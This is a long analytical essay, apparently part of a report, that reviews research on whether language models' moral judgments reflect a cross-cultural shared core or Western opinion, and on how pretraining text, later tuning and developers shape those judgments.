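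The researchers used software that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, whatever languages they are in. The morals GPT-4o and Gemini gave for the stories resembled each human answer more than the human answers resembled one another. The models' morals also varied much less between languages than the human answers did. For one story, the word "justice" or its equivalent appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Translation doesn't seem to have distorted the human answers, since people who read a story in its original language agreed with one another about as much as people who read a translation.

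Wu and Piper describe the models' narrow range as cultural flattening, but their human data contain little cultural variation to flatten. Morals from two people who spoke different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. For people who shared a language, the average was only about 0.01 higher, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the variation was between individuals. A single model's answers will also naturally be more alike than those of many people, as with the models that answered one question 200 times. It would be fairer to compare a model with one person who answered in several languages.

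The content of the morals is better evidence for a shared core. Wu and Piper had two models label each moral using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. Security and benevolence were common in the human morals and especially common in the models' morals, which expressed rarer or more contested values, such as power and pleasure, less often. Benevolence ranks near the top in most societies, so the models favored values that people widely share. The labels may exaggerate this preference, because models state values more explicitly than people do. GPT-4o labeled 36 percent of the human morals as expressing none of the ten values, compared with 3 percent of the models'.

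Readers in all 14 languages took part in a follow-up survey. They slightly preferred morals written by people from their own country and language to those written by people from elsewhere, but they liked GPT-4o's morals better than either. The main prompts told each model to answer as a native speaker from a particular country, so a lack of instructions about culture doesn't explain the models' narrow range. GPT-4o gave similar morals whether it answered as an Egyptian or as a Korean.

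## Whether models know the moral norms of other societies

GPT-4o may have drawn similar lessons when answering as an Egyptian and as a Korean because it never learned how the two differ, or because it learned this but didn't use it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by asking the model for an estimated norm, which is its estimate of how people in a named country judge an act.

A model that can report every society's norms but gives Western verdicts when nobody names a country has a Western default that ignorance can't explain. GPT-4o behaved this way. When Tao and colleagues named Jordan, its answers moved most of the way to Jordanian opinion. A model may lack the material for any cross-cultural core if it can't report the norms of most societies, and supporters of the shared-core view would then have to explain where its core came from.

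Ignorance of this kind would not refute their view, because the argument from pretraining requires Egyptians' moral opinions to be in the training text but doesn't require the model to learn which passages Egyptians wrote. Still, a model trained on a great deal of Egyptian writing should describe Egyptians better than one trained mostly on what foreigners write about them.

### Estimates for 48 countries

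Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the current moral foundations questionnaire, which has 36 items, according to Haslett and colleagues. They compared the models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the researchers asked each question ten times, collecting 103,680 responses. The team ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

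For each country, they calculated the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the model's six scores and the human ones, on the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale. The invented scores below show what this distance can leave out.

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Model A | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
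| Model B | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Both models' estimates are 0.73 away from people's actual scores. Model A ranks the six moral concerns correctly but underestimates how strongly people hold each one. Model B gets the overall level of concern exactly right but ranks care and authority highest, when loyalty should be highest. To tell these errors apart, a researcher also has to check whether each estimate is too high or too low.

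In a similar study by Zewail and colleagues, GPT models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries, especially less Western ones. The errors were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a map with the same regional pattern for GPT-4o, whose estimates of overall concern were more accurate for Western nations.

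These errors look more like a flattering stereotype of Westerners and an unflattering one of other groups than a simple projection of Western opinion onto everyone. A model that projected Western opinion would be accurate about the West, but these models made Westerners seem more moral than they say they are.

The researchers checked whether using English had caused the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

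A second check used a questionnaire about the seven cooperative behaviors that Curry and colleagues had looked for in the ethnographic record, with human data from 63 countries and 29 languages. The models' errors were again large for non-Western populations. This is a problem for the shared-core view, because these behaviors are among the best candidates for a universal morality, and so are the norms we would most expect models to have learned well for every society.

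### Other explanations for the errors

Part of the underestimation could come from how people use rating scales. If Nigerians agree more readily than Canadians with statements of any kind, they will score higher on all six foundations without caring more about any of them, and a model that doesn't account for this will underestimate every Nigerian score. Mohammadi and colleagues mention a similar problem with the ten-point scale of the World Values Survey, since people in some cultures may avoid extreme ratings. A habit of agreeing would not explain why the estimates were worse for some foundations than for others. Comparing only the order of the six foundations within each country would remove the effect of this habit and show how much of the error remains.

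The questions are a less likely cause. Mohammad Atari, who worked on the 48-country study, had earlier led the questionnaire's development with the aim of going beyond WEIRD morality (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024).

The main sample is a bigger worry because people answered online and may be better educated and more connected to the wider world than other people in their countries. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. This gives older Moroccans in the sample more influence on the results, but it doesn't correct for how they differ from older Moroccans who have never been online.

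This bias may well have made the models look more accurate than they are. Educated, well-connected Moroccans probably put less weight on purity than other Moroccans do. If so, a representative sample would have a higher purity score, and the models' estimates, already too low, would be further off.

Atari also told Dolan that the models may be more accurate about countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press could help by producing more text about what people think, but such countries also tend to be rich, democratic and Western.

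### How well people do the same task

People misjudge other groups' morals too, and Atari gives this as a reason for testing the models. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Americans filled in an earlier moral foundations questionnaire as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. On one measure of concern about harm, their guesses for a typical conservative averaged 2.46, while real conservatives in the sample averaged 3.43. Participants generally got the direction of the political differences right but exaggerated their size, whether they were answering for their own side or the other.

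In *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020) used a similar design in Pakistan, where 150 men and 150 women answered for themselves and then as a typical member of the other sex. Both studies involve groups who live side by side, so neither can show how well a German who may never have met a Nigerian would estimate Nigerians' answers.

A proper human baseline would have people in many countries estimate one another's answers to the same 36 items. Without it, the 48-country study shows that models are a poor substitute for surveying Nigerians, but it does not show that models know less about Nigeria than the average foreigner does. The comparison with Nigerians' own answers matters more for the shared-core view, while the human baseline would be more useful to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or a colleague.

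### What older models' low scores show

A model might know what Moroccans think of divorce without being able to predict their score on an abstract moral foundation such as purity. In three studies from 2025, Hadi Mohammadi and colleagues at Utrecht University used the World Values Survey and Pew's 2013 survey to test models' estimates of moral views on particular acts.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* tests five models with fewer than 800 million parameters, including two sizes of GPT-2. The researchers first checked whether the models' estimates varied most on the acts that divide countries most. On the World Values Survey topics, the correlations ran from −0.20 to −0.04, none distinguishable from zero. BLOOM and Qwen ranked homosexuality among the topics that countries agree on most, although only sex before marriage divided countries more in the survey.

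They then sorted countries into groups twice, once by survey answers and once by the models' estimates. On a measure where 1 means the two groupings are identical and 0 means they match no better than chance, Qwen scored 0.29 on the World Values Survey and the others scored close to zero. Finally, they had the models complete sentences about whether people in two countries judge an act similarly. The models were right about half the time, about what guessing would achieve, and GPT-2 Large gave nearly the same answer to every question.

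The study's best-known conclusion is that models understate the differences between countries. On a typical World Values Survey topic, the variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. This is its weakest result, because the models' scores are differences between log probabilities and the survey's are average ratings, so comparing the sizes of their variances reveals little. The tests that used only the order or grouping of countries avoid this problem.

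*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* extended the work to larger models. Correlations with the World Values Survey ranged from −0.41 for the smallest Qwen to 0.54 for GPT-3.5. Larger models didn't always score higher. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored −0.33, while Gemma with 9 billion scored 0.44. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and scale can improve a model's match with cross-cultural norms. But they measured the open models' judgments from word probabilities and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for a number, so part of the difference between these groups may come from the method.

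The third study, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), suggests that the results depend heavily on the method. It repeated the test on some of the same models and scored each one in two ways. The table gives correlations with the World Values Survey.

| Model | Earlier study | *EvalMORAAL*, word probabilities | *EvalMORAAL*, rating after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
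| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

For Llama 3.3, the first two columns both come from word probabilities. The two studies used the same sentence templates, but *EvalMORAAL* replaced two of the five pairs of moral terms and averaged the probabilities over the fragments of each phrase instead of adding them. If such changes can raise a correlation from 0.04 to 0.66, the near-zero scores of older models are poor evidence that those models don't know other societies' norms. The earlier study chose a different method for GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface did not provide word probabilities, so the word-probability scores for OpenAI's models are puzzling.

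The scoring also distorts the earlier study's list of difficult topics, where average errors were highest for political violence (0.95), suicide (0.92) and stealing (0.84). Suppose a model with no information about moral norms scores every act 0, the middle of the scale from −1 to 1. Its error is 0.85 on an act that a country rates −0.85 but only 0.15 on one rated −0.15. Its errors are therefore largest on the acts that people condemn most, even if those acts are no harder to judge than the rest.

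The human figures are also flawed. The first two studies replaced "don't know" and similar codes with 0 before averaging, on a scale where the harshest real answer is 1. If a tenth of a country's respondents don't answer and the rest average 4, the country's average falls to 3.6. Countries where many people avoid a question about homosexuality would therefore look stricter than they are. *EvalMORAAL* converts the scale first, so a missing answer counts as neutral and pulls the average toward the middle.

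### What a correlation of 0.90 can show

*EvalMORAAL* tested 20 models, the newest from around the start of 2025. The researchers prompted each model to recall a country's main norms about an act, reason about whether people in that culture accept it, and give a score from −1 to 1. They repeated this five times for each of 1,357 country-topic pairs and averaged the scores. Claude 3 Opus matched the World Values Survey best, with a correlation of 0.90, followed by GPT-4o and Gemini Pro at 0.89. On the Pew topics, the same three models had correlations of 0.86 to 0.89.

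Predicting which acts people everywhere condemn raises a pooled correlation like this one, but it can't fully explain 0.90. In the study of small models, the variance between countries on the same act averaged 0.075. A model that predicted each act's worldwide average for every country would reach 0.90 only if those averages had a variance of about 0.32 (a standard deviation of 0.57), because 0.32/(0.32 + 0.075) is 0.81, the square of 0.90. The real averages are much closer together, since the mean over all acts is −0.58 and even divorce, one of the more accepted acts, averages only −0.15. Claude 3 Opus must therefore have used some information about individual countries.

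The information may have been crude. A rule such as "rich Western countries are permissive about sex and other countries are strict" would predict much of the variation between countries. But it would miss differences like the one in Pew's 2025 figures, where most Nigerians but only 30 percent of Kenyans call divorce wrong. A stricter test would be whether the model can rank the countries within a region on each topic separately.

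In *EvalMORAAL*, the correlation averaged over the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, with the poorest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. The best models showed the same pattern.

The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because a correlation depends on how widely the ratings spread as well as on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 everywhere. The correlation will be 0.89 in a region where ratings of the acts have a standard deviation of 0.4. It will be only 0.71 in a region where people condemn nearly all the acts and the standard deviation is 0.2, although the model is just as accurate there. Average errors by region would show how much of the gap this explains. The distances that Zewail and colleagues measured don't have this weakness, and they were also larger outside the West.

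The errors by topic in *EvalMORAAL* are less trustworthy. Mohammadi and colleagues report that political violence, terrorism and wife-beating were among the hardest topics, and suggest that opinion on them varies strongly between cultures. But the study of small models lists wife-beating and violence against other people among the acts on which countries agree most. The models also condemned wife-beating strongly, with an average score of −0.87. Since people nearly everywhere condemn it too, that score is hard to reconcile with the reported errors of 0.37 to 0.55.

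The disagreements between models are more revealing. The researchers found 348 conflicts, which they defined as cases where two models' scores for the same country and topic differed by at least 0.38. In 70 percent of these, the models split into two groups, typically one permissive and one restrictive, often over homosexuality, abortion or divorce in countries where religion has a strong influence. The models' estimates of public opinion therefore conflict on the same topics that best separate the shared-core view from the Western-opinion view.

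### Memorized survey tables

A model could also do well on these tests by repeating published results. Pew's 2013 figures and the World Values Survey averages were online for years before developers trained GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and journalists and researchers have quoted them many times.

A model that has memorized Pew's figures on Egypt knows something about Egyptian morality, just as an anthropologist who had read the report would, and a chatbot can use those figures to help a traveler. But they cover only eight topics, so they don't help with a question about a debt between cousins. Recalling them is also not evidence that models learn norms from the way people in each society write, because if the knowledge came from pollsters, the model may have learned very little from Egyptians' own words.

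Memorization could explain why models do well on the World Values Survey but poorly on the moral foundations questionnaire, whose country averages are probably much rarer on the web. The questionnaire's abstractness could explain the difference equally well, so the difference is only weak evidence of memorization.

A better test uses questions on which opinion has changed, such as divorce in Kenya, where disapproval fell sharply between Pew's 2013 and 2025 surveys. A model that repeats the 2013 results should greatly overestimate current disapproval, while one that has learned from recent Kenyan writing should come closer to the 2025 figure. The test works only with models whose training ended before Pew published the 2025 results.

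Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, acknowledge the risk that models have already seen the data they are tested on, but think the task largely avoids this problem because models have to predict what share of a group chose each answer. That is reassuring for raw data files with one row per person, but less so for opinion polls, because polling organizations publish those percentages.

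### Whether the gap is closing

*SIMBENCH* combines 20 collections of human answers, including the Moral Machine, and tests 45 models. The score depends on the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into another:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / distance of an even split from people)

If 80 percent of people would spare the larger group and a model predicts 90 percent, its distance is 0.10. Predicting an even split would give a distance of 0.30, so the model scores 67. A model that predicts 100 percent scores only 33, even though it correctly predicts the majority's choice. In practice, the researchers divide by an average over each collection, which keeps the score stable when people are almost evenly split.

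The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41, and most models scored below 20. The collections also cover gambles, jokes and personality tests, so the scores measure how well models predict people in general and only partly measure moral knowledge.

Hu and colleagues also found that scores rose steadily with model size and correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't help, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it (39) than without. These results suggest that better-informed models will predict people better. But instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided, so a chatbot may describe shared norms well but disputed ones poorly. Models also had particular trouble predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups.

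The gap between regions narrows only if estimates improve faster outside the West, so a higher average doesn't necessarily narrow it. In *EvalMORAAL*, newer models were not reliably better overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.77, below the older Gemini Pro at 0.89, and o1-preview, which reasons at length, scored 0.77, below the older GPT-4 at 0.85.

The newest GPT model that Dolan names in the 48-country study is GPT-4o, from May 2024, so the study can't show how the leading systems of late 2026 would do. Newer models have had mixed results on related tasks. GPT-5 matched national opinion best in Liu and colleagues' study, but GPT-5.6 Terra did little better than older models in da Silva and colleagues' test of imitating social groups. Repeating the 48-country test on current models would show directly how well they do, and it would need no new human data.

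## Where the leaning comes from: training text, later training and the developer

GPT-4o can describe Jordanian opinion quite well, so its Western default can't be due to a lack of knowledge. The default must have entered either during pretraining, in which case it reflects what people wrote, or later in training, in which case it reflects the choices of the developer and of the people who wrote or rated sample replies.

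The source of the leaning matters most for the shared-core view, because its main argument is that models learn common norms, such as the one against bribery, from pretraining text and not from a company's policy. The Western-opinion view could hold whichever the source is, but the source would affect whose opinions the models reflect, since millions of people write online and far fewer write guidelines or rate replies. A mixture of the two sources would fit the no-population view, because no country's people learned their morality from a combination of web text and company training.

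### How much of the text is English

The leading developers disclose little about their training text, so the best public figures are for the web, the source of most of that text. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 49.5 percent of websites were in English in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0 percent and German at 5.9 percent. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates a much lower share for English, at 20 percent of web pages, with Chinese at 19 percent, Spanish at 8 percent and Hindi at 4 percent.

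Part of the gap probably comes from what each organization counts, since one website can have pages in many languages. The choice of sites matters too. Among the million most visited sites, OBDILCI estimates Chinese at 3 percent and Hindi at under 1 percent, while English stays at about 22 percent. A developer who favored popular sites would collect a much smaller share of Chinese and Hindi text than the web as a whole contains.

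Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses the archive's 2026 language table to show how little text some large populations supply. The 1.7 billion is rough because the analysis has speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages it lists. Developers also filter the archive and change the proportions before training, so these percentages don't give a language's share of any particular model's training text.

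Even an exact share would not show whose moral views the text contains. An English page about marriage in Kenya could come from a Nairobi newspaper, an American travel blog or a missionary's memoir. Common Crawl groups web addresses by continent when their endings indicate a location, but .com and .net do not. These statistics therefore don't show how much of the text about Kenya was written by Kenyans. If outsiders wrote most of it, a model would learn their impressions of Kenyan morality. Learning from outsiders might explain why models underestimated the moral concern of people in countries such as Nigeria and Morocco, but no study described here has tested that explanation.

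The kind of text matters as well as the language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) points out that English advice writing, such as self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is heavily individualist. Its audit of personal advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini found average scores of about 4.5 for autonomy and 2.8 for family orientation, on a scale where 3 is neutral. The paper suggests three causes: the training text, the raters, and feedback from users who like being told to follow their own path. All three would push the advice the same way, so the scores can't show which one matters most.

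### What base models already contain

Researchers can look for the effect of training text alone in a base model, which has only been pretrained. The most detailed study of such models' internals is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which compares seven base models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba with their tuned versions.

The researchers gave each model short scenarios about one moral concern, care, and averaged its internal activity, a long list of numbers. They subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a "care direction". They then measured how far along this direction the model placed Reddit posts that people had already labeled by moral concern. They did the same for fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

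All five directions separated the posts in every base model, though some did so only faintly. The study's minimum is that a post with the right label outscored one without it more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the directions do affect models' answers. Adding one to a model's activity raised its score for the corresponding concern on the moral foundations questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change was nearly proportional to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

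Chinese and Western models therefore both learn these distinctions from text alone, but this is weak evidence for a shared moral core. A person who sees nothing wrong with casual sex can still tell that a sermon against it is about purity, and a model may likewise recognize a moral concept without making the judgment. The test posts were also in English, so the study can't show whether a model's idea of purity is closer to an Egyptian's or an American's.

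Later training changed these directions differently in each family. It made care more distinct in a small Llama model and purity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five concerns less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. The largest Llama model hardly changed.

Some value differences between base models also survive training on human feedback. In that training, a developer often builds a reward model, usually from an existing language model, that learns to score replies as human raters would. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. One developer had trained one of each on the same ratings. When the two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love"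 and the Llama-based model to versions of "freedom".

Across many prompts and words, reward models based on Llama favored words about individual achievement, while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the two families' base models. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and persisted.

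So using the same raters does not guarantee the same values. Because Gemma and Llama both come from American companies, the developer's country can't explain the difference. Two collections of mostly Western text can evidently produce different emphases. But scoring single words is very different from judging an act. A model that scores "freedom" above "love" might still give the same verdict on divorce as one that scores "love" higher.

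### What later training changes

Early comparisons suggested that later training adds a political leaning. According to Ziaei's *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback leaned left relative to American demographic groups and represented people over 65 poorly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Rozado in which most chat models leaned left on political quizzes, while their base versions were comparatively neutral.

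A base model's neutral score on a political quiz is ambiguous, because a model that answered at random would also land near the center. Later training may have given these models their leaning, or it may have taught them to answer coherently and so exposed a leaning they already had.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided part of this problem by giving the same base models different training. They tuned four small models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on one of two public collections of sample replies. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca of synthetic instructions and answers. They then asked the tuned models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

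The choice of tuning dataset changed the models' opinions. After tuning on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. After tuning on Alpaca, it rose by 0.01, while the probability of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way, although neither dataset's makers set out to teach a view on immigration. In WildChat, 72 percent of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67 percent were supportive.

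Bhatia and colleagues conclude that training on preferred and rejected replies does little to change what a model has learned from the sample replies. They convincingly attribute this to the two standard collections they used, in which the preferred reply usually differs from the rejected one in style or length, and rarely in the opinion it expresses. When they built pairs of replies that took opposite sides, one common training method raised support for immigration by 0.53.

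But "little" is too strong a word for their own figures. On climate change, standard preference data raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, also found sizable changes at this stage in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developer has published every version and all the data. Values related to safety rose during training on sample replies and fell again during training on preferences. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the work, reports much less change in the final stage, when the model practiced tasks with checkable answers.

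A company can also change a model's values by training it for something else. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers taught a model compassion for animals before its later training. In every language tested, tuning the model to be helpful then eroded that compassion, while tuning it to write code preserved it. The two kinds of tuning also affected the model's general moral reasoning differently, but only in English. An effect in only one language would look like a cultural difference to a researcher who saw only the finished model.

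### Whether tuning creates a gap between Western and other countries

Ziaei compared models with opinion in different countries, which none of these experiments did. The study used Llama 3.1 70B and the successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model built on it. The models read short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions, including ones on homosexuality and wife-beating.

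The table shows how much the predictions varied within each country, as a share of how much real answers varied. A value of 1 means the same spread, and a low value means the model predicted nearly the same answers for everyone in the country.

| Training completed | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Sample replies | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preferences between replies | 0.86 | 0.49 |
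| Tasks with checkable answers | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap between the two groups of countries opened during training on sample replies and never closed. This suggests that the developer's choices, rather than web text, led the model to portray Nigerians as more like one another than Australians are.

Noise could produce some of the same pattern. The base model predicted 50.3 percent of answers correctly, slightly below the 52.6 percent from always choosing the most common answer to each question. Random errors widen the spread for every country and so hide differences between them. If the base model's predictions were the next version's plus equal random error in both groups, a spread of 1.21 for WEIRD countries would correspond to about 1.00 for the others. Noise could therefore hide roughly half of the gap, though probably not all of it. The gap also depends on the base model, since it was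 small or absent in Qwen 3.5 9B at every stage that Ziaei tested.

The question on wife-beating comes closest to a shared norm. GPT-4o predicted "never justifiable", or 1 on the ten-point scale, for every respondent, including the Kenyans, whose real answers averaged 3.44. Ziaei suspects that training has taught models the socially desirable answer. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o always predicted the most common answer worldwide, which was also 1. Either way, its predictions overstate how much people agree. Because they are about other people's answers, they also don't show when GPT-4o acquired its own view of wife-beating.

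### Differences between companies

If later training matters, models from different companies should differ even when the companies share a country. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to read 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing and rate how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for a 2015 study. In one description, an employee breaches loyalty by joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

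The models and the Americans ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order. On average, though, the models were harsher than the Americans about breaches of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about breaches of loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals show the same pattern, so the models lean toward the liberal side of American opinion, which averages for whole countries would miss. Some of the difference could be due to timing, since the Americans' ratings are about a decade older than the models.

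Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American average. But Takemoto found larger models closer to the Moral Machine average, so whether larger models judge more like people depends on the moral question and on which people they are compared with.

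Kirgis thinks raters and sample replies may explain the grouping by company, but he does not claim to have shown this, because companies also choose their own pretraining text. He suggests that the models' leniency about disloyalty could come from training for honesty. An employee who tells competitors the truth about a bad year is disloyal but honest, and a model trained to value honesty might judge him less harshly.

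Written principles are another possible cause. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies train recent models to show a particular character. Before running his test, Kirgis predicted that Anthropic's use of written rules might make its models respond more to fairness and loyalty than OpenAI's. The result for loyalty fits, but the companies differ in so many other ways that it is weak evidence about the rules. The effect of an instruction to stay neutral on contested questions would be easier to recognize. The model would refuse to rate abortion or put it in the middle of the scale while still condemning bribery, though a researcher could easily mistake this for a moderate opinion. Only the developer could properly test the instruction's effect, by training two copies of a model that differ only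 in that instruction.

### Chinese and Western models

Several studies have found that a model reflects the country where its developer is based. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models consistently put autonomy first while Chinese models favor harmony. They attribute this difference to pretraining and human feedback in turn, but comparing finished models can't separate their effects.

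In *AI models as cultural beings* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Tan, Han and colleagues gave psychological questionnaires to two versions of the American chatbot ChatGPT and two of ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The models mostly reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of the country they came from. In an experiment, people came up with more useful ideas for local tasks, but not global ones, when they worked with a model from their own culture.

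These results seem to contradict Haslett and colleagues' finding that ten Chinese models leaned toward American moral opinion almost as strongly as ten American ones. *The Economist*'s 2026 test also placed some Chinese and American models close together on the cultural map.

Both sets of findings could be true, because autonomy and harmony are partly about how to treat other people, while Haslett and colleagues mainly asked which acts are justifiable. A Chinese model could advise a daughter to avoid a quarrel with her parents and still rate homosexuality as no less justifiable than an American model does.

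The results may also depend on which models and languages researchers test. Tan and colleagues tested versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT and ErnieBot, which date from 2022 and 2023, and later Chinese models may be less distinctive. *Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* describes a similar contrast between GPT-4 and Claude, which were more individualist and direct, and DeepSeek and Qwen, which were more collectivist. But GPT-4 changed its style when prompted in Chinese, so a researcher who questioned each model in its home language would exaggerate the influence of the developer's country.

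Other studies group models differently. Kirgis found that DeepSeek's two models were close to those of Meta and xAI, and closer to the American public than the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked models to choose between a local custom and a personal preference, such as whether a visitor to the United States should tip 15 to 20 percent or round up the bill. Qwen and DeepSeek mostly followed the custom, as the contrast between harmony and autonomy would suggest, but Mistral, from France, followed it most rigidly. Llama and GPT allowed the preference more often.

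Borah and colleagues also compared base models with their tuned versions. Tuning made Llama much more willing to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more so, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the custom. One Chinese and one Western model moved in each direction, so tuning did not push models toward the values of the developer's country. All but one of the models in the main comparison were small (eight billion parameters or fewer), though larger ones showed similar tendencies.

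Shared tuning data could explain why models from different countries sometimes agree. In the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, tuning on WildChat made both Llama and Qwen more neutral about immigration, and tuning on Alpaca made both more supportive. WildChat's replies came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so any model trained on them picks up some of its habits, whatever country the developer is in. Pretraining can have the same effect because the web now contains a good deal of chatbot-written text, so a base model from 2026 may partly reflect decisions that an American company made in 2022.

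### What a clean test would need

To separate these causes, researchers need models that differ in only one respect. Statistical adjustment can't fully replace such models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses a regression on 106 models to separate the effects of size, tuning and model family. But "family" combines the pretraining text, the raters and the company's rules, and because these always vary together, the regression can't separate their effects.

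Swapping base models and tuning data is more informative. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tuned different base models on the same sets of instructions and measured their cognitive biases, or systematic errors in reasoning. The biases depended mainly on the base model and little on the instructions. The results on immigration suggest that moral opinions are easier to change than these biases. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tuned copies of one Qwen model on cultural data for different countries, including China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. This isolates the effect of the tuning data but doesn't measure the effect of the pretraining text.

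The full test would need four models. A developer would pretrain one base model on text by American writers and another on an equal amount of text by Chinese writers. Each set of text would include enough of both languages for the models to understand the same questions. The developer would then tune two copies of each base model, one with replies and ratings from Americans and the other with replies and ratings from Chinese people, using the same requests and guidelines for all four. The ratings of divorce below are invented.

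| | American raters | Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American text | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Chinese text | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Here, changing the pretraining text moves the rating by 2.5 points and changing the raters moves it by 1 point, so most of the difference would come from pretraining. On bribery, the shared-core view predicts a low rating in all four combinations of text and raters, and in both base models before tuning.

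Base models often fail to answer direct questions, so the researchers would have to use a measure that works for both base and tuned models, such as the probabilities each model assigns to approving and disapproving endings of a sentence. They would also need several wordings of each question, in both languages. Small models would make the experiment affordable, but someone would have to check whether the results hold for large ones.
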